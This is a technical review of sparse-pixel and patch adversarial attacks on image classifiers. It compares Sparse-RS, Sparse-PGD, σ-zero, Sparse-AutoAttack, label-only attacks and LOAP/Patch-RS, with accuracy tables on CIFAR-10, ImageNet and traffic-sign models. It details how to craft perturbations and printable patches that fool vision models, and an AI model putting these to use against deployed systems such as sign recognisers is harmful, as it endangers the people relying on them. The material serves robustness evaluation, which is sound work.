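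The 2026 experiments in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cover 13 CIFAR-10 settings and five ImageNet models, and Sparse-RS left lower accuracy than PGD0 in all 18 cases. Some of these gaps probably overstate Sparse-RS's advantage. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a 50-pixel budget, PGD0 left 48.2% accuracy, whereas Croce and colleagues had used it to reduce a similar network's accuracy to 18.8%. The newer test used a step size about one sixteenth as large, and small steps make PGD0 get stuck.

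### Re-testing the ABS defences

Sparse-RS can also help when an evaluator has the whole model but its gradients are impractical to compute. ABS and Binary ABS, two defences for MNIST digits by Schott and colleagues, classify an image by searching for the digit class whose generative model fits it best. Each prediction involves 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, so differentiating through it takes too much computation. Schott and colleagues had therefore tested L0 robustness with the label-only Pointwise Attack.

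Croce and colleagues attacked both defences on 100 test images with a budget of 12 pixels. The Pointwise Attack and CornerSearch reached errors of at most 31% for ABS and 28% for Binary ABS, while Sparse-RS reached 55% and 51%. Sparse-RS used five runs of 10,000 queries each, the same total as CornerSearch, so its advantage over CornerSearch came from a better search rather than more queries.

The error was measured on only 100 images, so the error on the full test set could plausibly be about ten points higher or lower. Even so, the earlier attacks missed adversarial examples for more than 20 of those images on each defence.

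### How many queries should the search need?

Croce and colleagues also derived a bound on the number of queries for a much simpler model, a linear two-class classifier with d binary input features. Flipping a feature changes the margin by a fixed weight, so the best attack flips the k features with the lowest weights. Measuring every weight would take about d queries. The bound is for the easier goal of finding any k of the m lowest weights by swapping one feature at a time.

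Suppose that i of the k selected features are already among the m lowest. A random swap adds another one if it removes one of the k − i poor features and brings in one of the m − i good features that are still unselected. The probability of this is

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k)

The search can't lose progress, because replacing a good feature with a poor one raises the loss and the algorithm rejects the swap. Adding up the expected waiting times for i = 0 to k − 1 gives

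expected queries < (d − k) k (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 colour values. With k = 50 and m = 10,000, the bound is 150,478 × 50 × 5.912 / 9,950, or about 4,470 queries. The exact sum is about 3,400. On average, the first good feature takes about 15 queries and the last takes about 756, because by then only one of the 50 selected features still needs replacing.

The reduction in queries depends on having many good features to choose from. With k = 50, the bound is lower than d only if m is above roughly 350, and finding exactly the 50 lowest weights would take about 12 million queries. The k in this formula counts colour values rather than pixels, so a budget of 50 pixels corresponds to k = 150. That raises the bound to about 16,000 queries, more than the 10,000 in the ImageNet experiments.

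The bound doesn't guarantee that the search will fool even a linear model, since k of the m lowest weights may not be enough to change the model's answer. It is only a rough guide for neural networks. Most are piecewise linear, so the analysis holds approximately near the original image, but repainting 50 pixels can move the image well outside that region, where a pixel's effect can depend on which other pixels have changed.

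*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives some evidence that the linear picture is reasonable for a single swap. At the points where the search was paused, the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of removing one pixel and adding the other. This doesn't show that a pixel's effect stays the same over thousands of swaps.

### Why checking the loss matters

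The same paper separates how an attack proposes changes from how it accepts them. Its attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to guide which pixels it changes and to set their colours. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps a swap only if the loss falls. When GRS accepted every swap instead, accuracy under attack was 9 to 29 points higher across the models tested. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing pixels uniformly at random instead of by gradient raised accuracy under attack by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on five CIFAR-10 settings. Checking each swap against the true loss therefore mattered much more than using the gradient to choose pixels.

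Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker, and the attack succeeds once at least ten of the 20 pixels it selects are helpful. An attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps on average. If the attack instead accepts every step and its gradients carry no information about which pixels are helpful, at most about one step in 70 million succeeds.

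Gradients can still save a lot of time when they are informative. On XCiT, a robust ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 40.3% with 50 pixels, while GRS reduced it to 26.4% and the better of two Sparse-PGD variants reduced it to 30.5%. With 100 pixels, the gap between Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD grew to 18 points. Ten thousand random swaps are probably too few for this many pixels in such a large image.

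The ranking can reverse on models trained against sparse attacks. On one such CIFAR-100 model, Zhong and colleagues found that Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 41.6% with a 10-pixel budget, while the two Sparse-PGD variants reduced it only to 56.8% and 58.0%. Sparse-AutoAttack includes Sparse-RS to cover cases like this.

### Later black-box attacks

*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) is the best-established successor to Sparse-RS among attacks that use the model's scores. It first generates a random image in which every colour value is 0 or 1. A selected pixel always takes its colour from this image, so the search only has to choose which pixels to replace.

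BruSLeAttack also learns from earlier swaps. If removing a pixel tends to raise the loss, the attack becomes more likely to keep that pixel later. When it adds pixels, it favours those whose new colour differs most from the original. Vo and colleagues report that it succeeds more often than Sparse-RS on ImageNet within 10,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still treats BruSLeAttack as the state of the art for sparse perturbations.

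More recent attacks have not clearly replaced Sparse-RS for fixed pixel budgets. *GreedyPixel* (2025) introduces an attack that changes pixels one at a time and compares it with BruSLeAttack at 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GreedyPixel with a strict pixel limit on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. GreedyPixel left 48% to 69% accuracy, compared with 6% to 18% for Sparse-RS, even though it had access to the target model's gradients. GreedyPixel fixes the order of the pixels at the start and never revises it, so a poor early choice permanently uses up part of the budget. *STROKE* (2026) addresses a different threat model, because it searches for structured occlusions instead of freely placed pixels.

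### Attacks that see only the label

Sparse-RS can't work when a model returns only the predicted class, because it relies on small improvements in the margin, and most swaps leave the label unchanged. Label-only attacks instead start from an image that the model misclassifies and restore as much of the original image as they can while keeping the result misclassified. In a targeted attack, the starting image can be a real picture of the target class.

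The Pointwise Attack restores values greedily. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which keeps a population of masks that mark which pixels still come from the starting image. SparseEvo combines masks, restores more pixels at random, and replaces the worst mask if the resulting image is still adversarial and closer to the original in L2 distance. In one example, it made an ImageNet model classify a traffic light as a street sign by changing 78 pixels.

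*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores colour values in groups, which shrink as fewer changed values remain. The attack tests up to 32 groups, keeps each restoration that preserves the error, and then forms new groups. A small neural network chooses how to form and order the groups, and keeps learning from one image to the next.

The experiments used 200 ImageNet images per attack type, with 5,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded by changing no more than a given share of colour values. For reference, it also includes PGD0 and σ-zero, a newer gradient attack that minimises the number of changed values.

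| Attack | Access | Untargeted, 0.1%, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, 0.1%, vision transformer | Targeted, 0.5%, ResNet-50 | Targeted, 0.5%, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo | Label | 21.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 15.5 |
| RLGPA | Label | 89.0 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 |
| PGD0 | Gradients | 74.0 | 46.5 | 73.5 | 41.5 |
| σ-zero | Gradients | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |

RLGPA did better than PGD0 in all four columns, although it used only labels. This is further evidence that PGD0 is a weak test of L0 robustness. But RLGPA did much worse than σ-zero under strict limits, and when limited to changing 0.1% of values, its targeted attacks succeeded on only 3.5% of images. The 0.1% limit allows changes to about 150 colour values, which RLGPA can spread over up to 150 different pixels, so it is not equivalent to a limit of 50 pixels.

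Learning which grouping rule to use seems to matter less than forming new groups during the attack. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the full method changed a median of 24.5 values, and a version that always used the same grouping rule changed 25.5, which is not a significant difference. When Zhou and colleagues prevented the attack from forming new groups as it ran, the median rose to 128.

Zhou and colleagues left score-based attacks out of the comparison because a query that returns scores gives much more information than one that returns only a label, so these results don't show that label-only attacks are better than Sparse-RS. An evaluator who can see the scores should normally use them. An exception is when a defence randomly rescales the logits, which makes scores from different queries hard to compare but leaves the label unchanged.

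## Which gradient attacks work under L0, and what does Sparse-AutoAttack add?

PGD0 gets stuck because its projection discards small changes to new pixels before they can build up enough for those pixels to be selected. Two newer gradient attacks avoid this. Sparse-PGD keeps a score for every pixel, including those it isn't currently changing, and σ-zero starts with many changes and removes the smallest. Sparse-AutoAttack runs two versions of Sparse-PGD followed by Sparse-RS, and it has become the usual ensemble for L0. The models with the highest robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack were trained against Sparse-PGD itself, and their figures are probably too high.

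### How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels

Zhong, Huang and Liu introduced Sparse-PGD in 2024 in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, and Zhong and Liu later extended it to patches and other shapes in *Sparse-PGD*. The attack writes the perturbation δ as a product:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p stores a colour change for every pixel, m is a mask that is 1 for the k pixels the attack changes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The only constraint on p is that each colour stays in its legal range, so the attack can update p with ordinary L-infinity PGD. Each step moves every value in p by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the result.

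The mask is harder to improve because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous score and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. Each iteration moves the scores a fixed distance along their gradient. The selection has no useful derivative, so the attack leaves it out of the gradient calculation.

Suppose again that the budget allows one pixel and that the attack has chosen pixel A, although B would be better. A's score is 2.0 and B's is 1.0, and each iteration raises B's score by 0.3. PGD0 would turn B black again after every step. Sparse-PGD keeps B's score between iterations, so B reaches 2.2 after four iterations and replaces A.

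The gradient for B's score depends on the colour stored for B. If that colour is a bad choice, changing B looks harmful to the attack and its score falls. Sparse-PGD handles this in two ways. The projected version uses a sparse gradient, which updates only the selected pixels' stored colours. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by a smooth function of the scores rather than by the mask. This function is always positive and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so in practice every pixel's stored colour moves by the same step size. The unprojected version is better than the projected one at exploring new selections, but worse at refining them.

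Small changes in the scores often don't change which pixels are selected. If the selection stays the same for three consecutive iterations and the model still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and tested them on Jiang and colleagues' L1-trained model, with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD0 without restarts left the model with 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into colours and a mask raised accuracy to 58.0%, so the split alone made the attack weaker. Adding continuous scores reduced accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random restarts reduced it to 18.1%.

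The split comes from an earlier attack, SAIF, which updates both parts with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, Frank-Wolfe finds the best allowed point for a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way there. SAIF reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 3.2% accuracy with 20 pixels, but it tends to get stuck on robust models. Gowal's L-infinity-trained model kept 40.4% accuracy under SAIF, compared with 9.0% under projected Sparse-PGD.

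### How σ-zero shrinks a perturbation

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack for L0. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With the default σ of 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack divides this sum by the number of colour values in the image and adds it to a loss based on the margin. Once the model misclassifies the image, the margin term is zero and the attack only has to reduce the sum. If it removes so much of the perturbation that the model classifies the image correctly again, the margin term becomes nonzero again.

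The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes, and each adds 1 to the true L0 norm. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. It raises τ while the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. On one CIFAR-10 model, versions without this threshold changed about 3,000 of the 3,072 values, while the full attack changed a median of 32.

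The threshold also explains why σ-zero doesn't get stuck the way PGD0 does. PGD0's projection keeps pixel B only if its change is larger than pixel A's, whereas σ-zero keeps any pixel that changes by more than τ. σ-zero can therefore keep both pixels until later steps remove the unnecessary one.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, giving each 1,000 iterations. On an L1-trained CIFAR-10 model by Croce and Hein, σ-zero changed a median of 32 colour values, while FMN, the best of the fast alternatives, changed 52. An attack by Brendel and colleagues, which starts from an image that is already misclassified, came closer to σ-zero's result but was much slower. On one robust ImageNet model, the Brendel attack changed a median of 14 values in 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero changed 13 in under three seconds.

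Other tests used fixed budgets, with 1,000 iterations for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS. σ-zero had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 22 of 26 combinations of model and budget. Its lead shrank in longer runs. On the Carmon model with a budget of 24 values, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images and Sparse-RS on 72.5%. With five times as many iterations for both, Sparse-RS led by 82.9% to 80.9%.

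σ-zero looks weaker when the budget counts pixels. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models with 20 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that σ-zero left 19% to 37% accuracy, compared with 5% to 14% for Sparse-AutoAttack. Part of the reason is probably that σ-zero counts a pixel's three colour values as separate changes. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, σ-zero came within 1.3 points of Sparse-AutoAttack or beat it on three of the four robust models. On the fourth, XCiT, it left 37.2% accuracy, compared with 28.4%.

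### What Sparse-AutoAttack runs, and what it leaves out

Sparse-AutoAttack runs three untargeted attacks in a fixed order:

1. Unprojected Sparse-PGD, for 10,000 iterations.
2. Projected Sparse-PGD, for 10,000 iterations.
3. Sparse-RS, for 10,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The order saves time but shouldn't affect the score. If a gradient calculation takes the same compute as two ordinary evaluations of the model, an image that no attack breaks takes the equivalent of 70,000 evaluations.

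Sparse-AutoAttack keeps AutoAttack's general design: it combines several attacks, including a gradient-free one, and has no settings to tune for each model. But Zhong and Liu dropped most of what made AutoAttack's gradient attacks strong. They report that adaptive step sizes, momentum (which blends each step with the previous one) and the DLR loss don't improve Sparse-PGD. They also found that one long untargeted run was stronger than several shorter targeted runs with the same total number of gradient calculations.

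Their strongest evidence is on step sizes. On the Jiang model, they varied the colour step from 1/16 of the colour range to the full range, and accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD stayed between 18.1% and 19.6%, so an adaptive schedule has little left to gain there. Their tables give no figures for momentum, the DLR loss or targeted runs. The choice of loss has some independent support. In an earlier version of GRS, switching from a loss that uses the margin near the decision boundary to plain cross-entropy made no significant difference in five CIFAR-10 settings.

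Leaving out the DLR loss could still be a mistake on models with very large logits, such as the Atzmon model. All three members of Sparse-AutoAttack use cross-entropy, including Sparse-RS, which can't distinguish a good swap from a bad one if the loss rounds to the same number for both. The published tests don't include a model of this kind. Dividing the logits by a constant before the test would be an easy precaution.

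### Results with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu tested 15 models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows 11 of them, with the percentage of images each still classified correctly. The last two, sAT and sTRADES, are their own models, which they trained against Sparse-PGD.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | PGD0 | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
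|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity (Gowal) | 87.4 | 25.2 | 40.4 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| L-infinity (Sehwag) | 84.6 | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L2 (Sehwag) | 89.8 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L2 (Rebuffi) | 91.8 | 25.5 | 57.3 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1 (Croce and Hein) | 80.7 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
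| L1 (Jiang) | 76.2 | 37.1 | 50.0 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| L0, with PGD0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| L0, with PGD0 and TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| L0, sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| L0, sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on every L-infinity and L0 model, and one of the two Sparse-PGD versions was the strongest on every L2 and L1 model. On the two L1 models, using Sparse-RS alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about eight points compared with the ensemble. The unprojected version of Sparse-PGD was stronger than the projected one on three of the four L2 models, by at most 1.5 points, and was clearly weaker on the L-infinity models.

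On the ten models trained under L-infinity, L2 or L1, the full ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points more than its best member did. This is a small gain for the extra computation. The larger benefit is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which member will work.

According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the best member probably varies because Sparse-PGD wins where the gradient can identify which pixels to keep. The experiments paused a search on 12 CIFAR-10 models and measured how well the gradient ranked the selected pixels by their true contribution to the attack. The rank correlation was at least 0.36 on the five models where Sparse-PGD did better than Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where it did worse.

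GRS uses the gradient to propose swaps and the loss to decide whether to accept them. On 17 of 18 settings across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a single run of GRS was either stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or less than one point weaker, using three sevenths of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum compute. The exception was Sehwag's L2-trained model, whose accuracy was 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed, and Sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that GRS missed, so an evaluator with enough compute should run both.

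### ImageNet-100 and traffic signs

Zhong and Liu also tested larger images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They let attacks change up to 200 pixels per image on ImageNet-100 and 600 on GTSRB, or 0.4% and 1.2% of a 224 × 224 image. Each figure comes from 500 images.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
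|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 83.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, PGD0 | 76.0 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 86.2 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.9 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| GTSRB, PGD0 | 99.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, sAT | 99.8 | 96.2 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 88.4 | 85.4 |

The traffic-sign results are the strongest reason to include gradient attacks. The PGD0-trained model kept 37.6% accuracy under Sparse-RS but fell to zero under both versions of Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS's 10,000 random swaps were probably too few, as on XCiT. On the sAT model, accuracy was three points lower under the ensemble than under either of its two strongest attacks, so those two attacks broke partly different images.

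SAIF reduced the sAT model's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 69.0%, nine points lower than either version of Sparse-PGD did. This result is an exception to Zhong and Liu's statement that Sparse-PGD is always the strongest white-box attack.

The GTSRB budget of 600 pixels is hard to relate to real signs because Zhong and Liu resized all the pictures to 224 × 224, and the originals range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250. One pixel of the smallest picture covers more than 200 pixels after resizing, so the budget covers fewer than three of that picture's original pixels.

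### Training models against Sparse-PGD

Sparse-RS is too slow for adversarial training. It is weak with fewer than about 100 queries, and training with 20 queries per image produced almost no robustness. Sparse-PGD is much stronger in short runs, so Zhong and Liu trained with 20 iterations of it.

sAT is ordinary adversarial training with this attack. sTRADES combines the attack with TRADES, a training method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on the original and attacked images. Twenty iterations are expensive, but shorter attacks work badly. With one iteration, accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack falls from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

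Several details of the training attack also have large effects on robust accuracy. To prepare sTRADES for a budget of 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu trained it with 120. Robust accuracy was 34.0% after training with 20 pixels, 61.7% with 120, and 55.5% with 200. They also chose between the projected and unprojected gradients at random for each batch. Using only the projected gradient gave 41.5%, and only the unprojected one 39.4%. Waiting for ten unchanged iterations instead of three before drawing new scores raised robust accuracy by ten points.

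Mixing the two gradients probably helps avoid the kind of overfitting that SLIDE caused under L1. It adds some variety, but all the training perturbations still come from Sparse-PGD.

### Do these models only resist the attack used in training?

Testing a model with the attack used to train it can greatly overstate its robustness. In Zhong and Liu's results, the model trained with PGD0 and TRADES kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-AutoAttack could likewise overstate the robustness of sAT and sTRADES, which are trained with Sparse-PGD, because two of its three attacks are versions of Sparse-PGD.

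On these two models, the Sparse-PGD attacks add almost nothing to Sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble's figures are within 0.1 points of those for its random search, Sparse-RS, alone. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 queries.

Other gradient attacks also fail on these models, at least with their usual settings. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero left 78.4% accuracy on sAT and 85.8% on sTRADES, and PGD0 did about as badly. In the same experiments, the gradient was misleading on these models' more resistant images, where its predictions for adding a pixel correlated negatively with the true effects (−0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES).

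GRS checks every swap against the true loss, and it found some adversarial examples that Sparse-AutoAttack had missed. On 2,000 images with a budget of 20 pixels, sAT's accuracy was 34.8% under GRS and 35.2% under Sparse-AutoAttack. For sTRADES, accuracy was 58.0% under GRS and 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES. If GRS were the only evidence, the objection would amount to a drop of three to five points in accuracy for these models.

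The σ-zero experiments give more reason for doubt. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero on two of Zhong and colleagues' L0-trained models, first with its default settings and then with σ = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.1. They gave the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. The table shows their success rates converted to robust accuracy. The models' error rates suggest that the first model is sTRADES and the second is sAT.

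| Attack | First model, 24 values | First model, 50 values | Second model, 24 values | Second model, 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 86.4 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 65.6 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 84.1 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 73.4 |
| Sparse-RS | 71.9 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| FMN | 60.4 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 21.8 |
| σ-zero, default | 87.6 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| σ-zero, adjusted | 55.2 | 15.0 | 45.4 | 9.9 |

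With 50 colour values, the adjusted σ-zero reduced the first model's accuracy to 15.0%, while the better version of Sparse-PGD left it at 78.6%. FMN also did far better than Sparse-PGD, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings, and gradients can be useful on these models. The adjusted σ-zero probably works because it keeps more of the small changes at the start and removes them gradually. Gradients are most reliable for small changes, and training on Sparse-PGD's perturbations exposes a model to few of them.

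These budgets count colour values rather than pixels, so the results don't directly correct the 20-pixel figures. Changing 50 values can affect up to 50 pixels, which is more than the 20-pixel test allows but well within the 120 pixels used in training. The 24-value budget is closer to the test. It allows at most four extra pixels but less than half as many colour values, and the adjusted attack reduced the first model's accuracy to 55.2%, below the 61.7% that Sparse-AutoAttack left on sTRADES. Sparse-RS had only a fifth of its usual queries in this comparison, so a full run would close some of its gap to σ-zero.

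It is therefore uncertain whether the L0-trained models are more robust than the L1-trained ones. Under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels, sTRADES kept 61.7% accuracy and the L1-trained models about 17%. With 50 colour values, the default σ-zero left 27.0% on Croce and Hein's L1-trained model and 17.1% on Jiang's, while the adjusted version left less than 17.1% on each L0-trained model. Running the adjusted σ-zero on all four models with a strict 20-pixel limit would show how much more robust the L0-trained models are, if at all. Until someone does this, an evaluator who tests a model trained against Sparse-PGD should add GRS, FMN and the adjusted σ-zero to Sparse-AutoAttack.

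## How should robustness to adversarial patches be tested?

An attacker can place an adversarial patch in few positions but has great freedom over its content. Gradient methods are good at optimising content, and on undefended ImageNet models they make better patches than random search does, whereas random search works better for scattered pixels. The measured robustness depends heavily on which kind of patch the evaluator tests.

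### Kinds of patch attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the attack as a sticker that makes a classifier report "toaster" whatever else is in view. They used gradients to find the patch p that maximises

E [ log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A rotates or rescales the patch by a transformation t and pastes it into image x at location l. The average is over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work across them. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG-16 classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

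This patch is universal, so one design has to work on any image. An image-specific patch only has to fool the model on the image it was made for. The position may be fixed in advance, random, or chosen by the attacker. Unlike most patch attacks, *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) uses ordinary stickers and searches only for a position and a rotation. Printing and colour distortion affect these less than they affect a pattern.

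Any universal patch that fools a model on some image is also a valid image-specific patch for that image. True robust accuracy therefore can't be higher for image-specific patches than for universal ones of the same size, and it can be much lower. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist 8 × 8 patches. Its error was 8.8% on unaltered images and 9.1% under universal patches aimed at one class, but 45.1% under image-specific patches.

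Testing patches in only one position can be just as misleading. Rao and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign model against patches in one spot near a corner. Its error was 3.0% with a patch in that spot, 85.6% with patches at random positions, and 93.9% when the attack could also move the patch. Even a model with ordinary training would have seemed fairly robust if tested only in that spot, where its error was 12.5%, compared with 95.4% at random positions.

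A digital attack sets every pixel exactly, while a printed patch has to work despite changes caused by the printer, the lighting and the camera angle. Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a commercial image-recognition app and found that it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest this was partly because they hadn't optimised its colours for printing. Printed tests help estimate practical risk, but the right test for a worst-case figure like AutoAttack's is a digital patch that is optimised for each image and can be placed anywhere on it.

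### Content and position are different problems

Once the patch's position is fixed, each of its colour values can be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. Optimising the patch is then the same problem as an L-infinity attack with a budget of 1 on a small part of the image. PGD can take a step and clip each value separately, and the projection doesn't undo its progress as it does in PGD0.

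PGD works well on adversarial frames, where the attacker has no position to choose. A frame is a thin border around the image whose colours the attacker sets freely. Croce and colleagues tested frames two pixels wide on 224 × 224 ImageNet images, and ordinary PGD fooled both VGG and ResNet-50 on 100% of the images. Their best random search, with 10,000 queries, succeeded on 90.2% for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet-50. In targeted attacks with frames three pixels wide, PGD again reached 100% on both networks, while random search reached 65.7% and 88.0%.

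The position of a patch is a discrete choice, and the gradient with respect to the patch's colours doesn't show the effect of moving it. But a 20 × 20 patch has only 205 × 205 = 42,025 possible positions on a 224 × 224 image, so trying a few moves at a time is a reasonable way to search them.

### LOAP and Patch-RS

Rao and colleagues' attack, location-optimized adversarial patches (LOAP), combines gradient steps for the content with trial and error for the position:

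1. Put a patch with random colours at a random position.
2. Move every colour value in the patch by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to the legal range.
3. Try shifting the patch, along with its content, a few pixels up, down, left and right. Make the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch where it is if none does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the patch that gave the highest loss.

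A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction at each step. In both versions the patch can get stuck at a mediocre position, so restarts help.

Patch-RS applies the random search of Sparse-RS to patches. It fills the initial patch with 1,000 overlapping squares of random sizes in the eight corner colours, then tries one random change at a time. In untargeted attacks, four of every five changes repaint a square inside the patch. On a 20 × 20 patch, these squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels, and later changes alter only one colour value. Every fifth change moves the whole patch, at first by up to 168 pixels in each direction, then by progressively less.

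Croce and colleagues compared these attacks on 500 ImageNet images. The score-based attacks could make up to 10,000 queries for untargeted 20 × 20 patches and 50,000 for targeted 40 × 40 patches. TPA, an older score-based attack, uses reinforcement learning and a dictionary of ready-made patches. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Access | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet-50 |
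|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP | Gradients | 98.3 | 82.2 | 99.4 | 94.8 |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | Scores | 55.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| TPA | Scores | 46.1 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Patch-RS | Scores | 87.8 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

LOAP did better than Patch-RS in every column, although the gap for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 is too small to mean much. It didn't need more computation than Patch-RS. If each gradient counts as two evaluations of the model, LOAP's 1,000 iterations took about 7,000 evaluations, including four trial shifts per iteration. The advantage seems to come mostly from the gradients rather than the position search, because LOAP's success rate collapsed when it had to estimate gradients from the scores.

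Patch-RS is still the better choice when an evaluator can't compute gradients, and it is a useful check for gradient masking. Its results also suggest that a patch's content is harder to optimize than its location and needs most of the search effort. When Croce and colleagues used nine out of ten changes to move the patch, instead of one in five, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 76.8% on VGG and from 79.5% to 72.0% on ResNet-50.

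Testing models trained against patches requires much longer attacks than testing ordinary models. With three restarts at random positions, ten gradient steps raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's error to 96.9%. On a model that Rao and colleagues had trained against randomly placed patches, three restarts gave 16.4% error with ten steps, 18.1% with 100 and 57.2% with 1,000. Thirty restarts of 100 steps use the same total number of steps as three restarts of 1,000 but gave only 33.0% error, so on this model at least, a few long runs work better than many short ones.

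By comparison, optimising the patch's position made little difference to the same model. Its error was 60.9% under the strongest attack with random positions and 63.3% when the attack could also move the patch. These figures count an image as broken if any of 33 runs succeeded, and 33 random starting points already cover much of the image.

### Universal patches without gradients

Croce and colleagues also used random search to make universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. The attack runs for 100,000 iterations and tests each change on 30 training images, with the patch at a random position on each. It replaces the images and positions every 10,000 iterations to avoid overfitting. The evaluation used 500 new images, 100 random positions per image and ten target classes. The success rate is the share of placements that made the model predict the target class.

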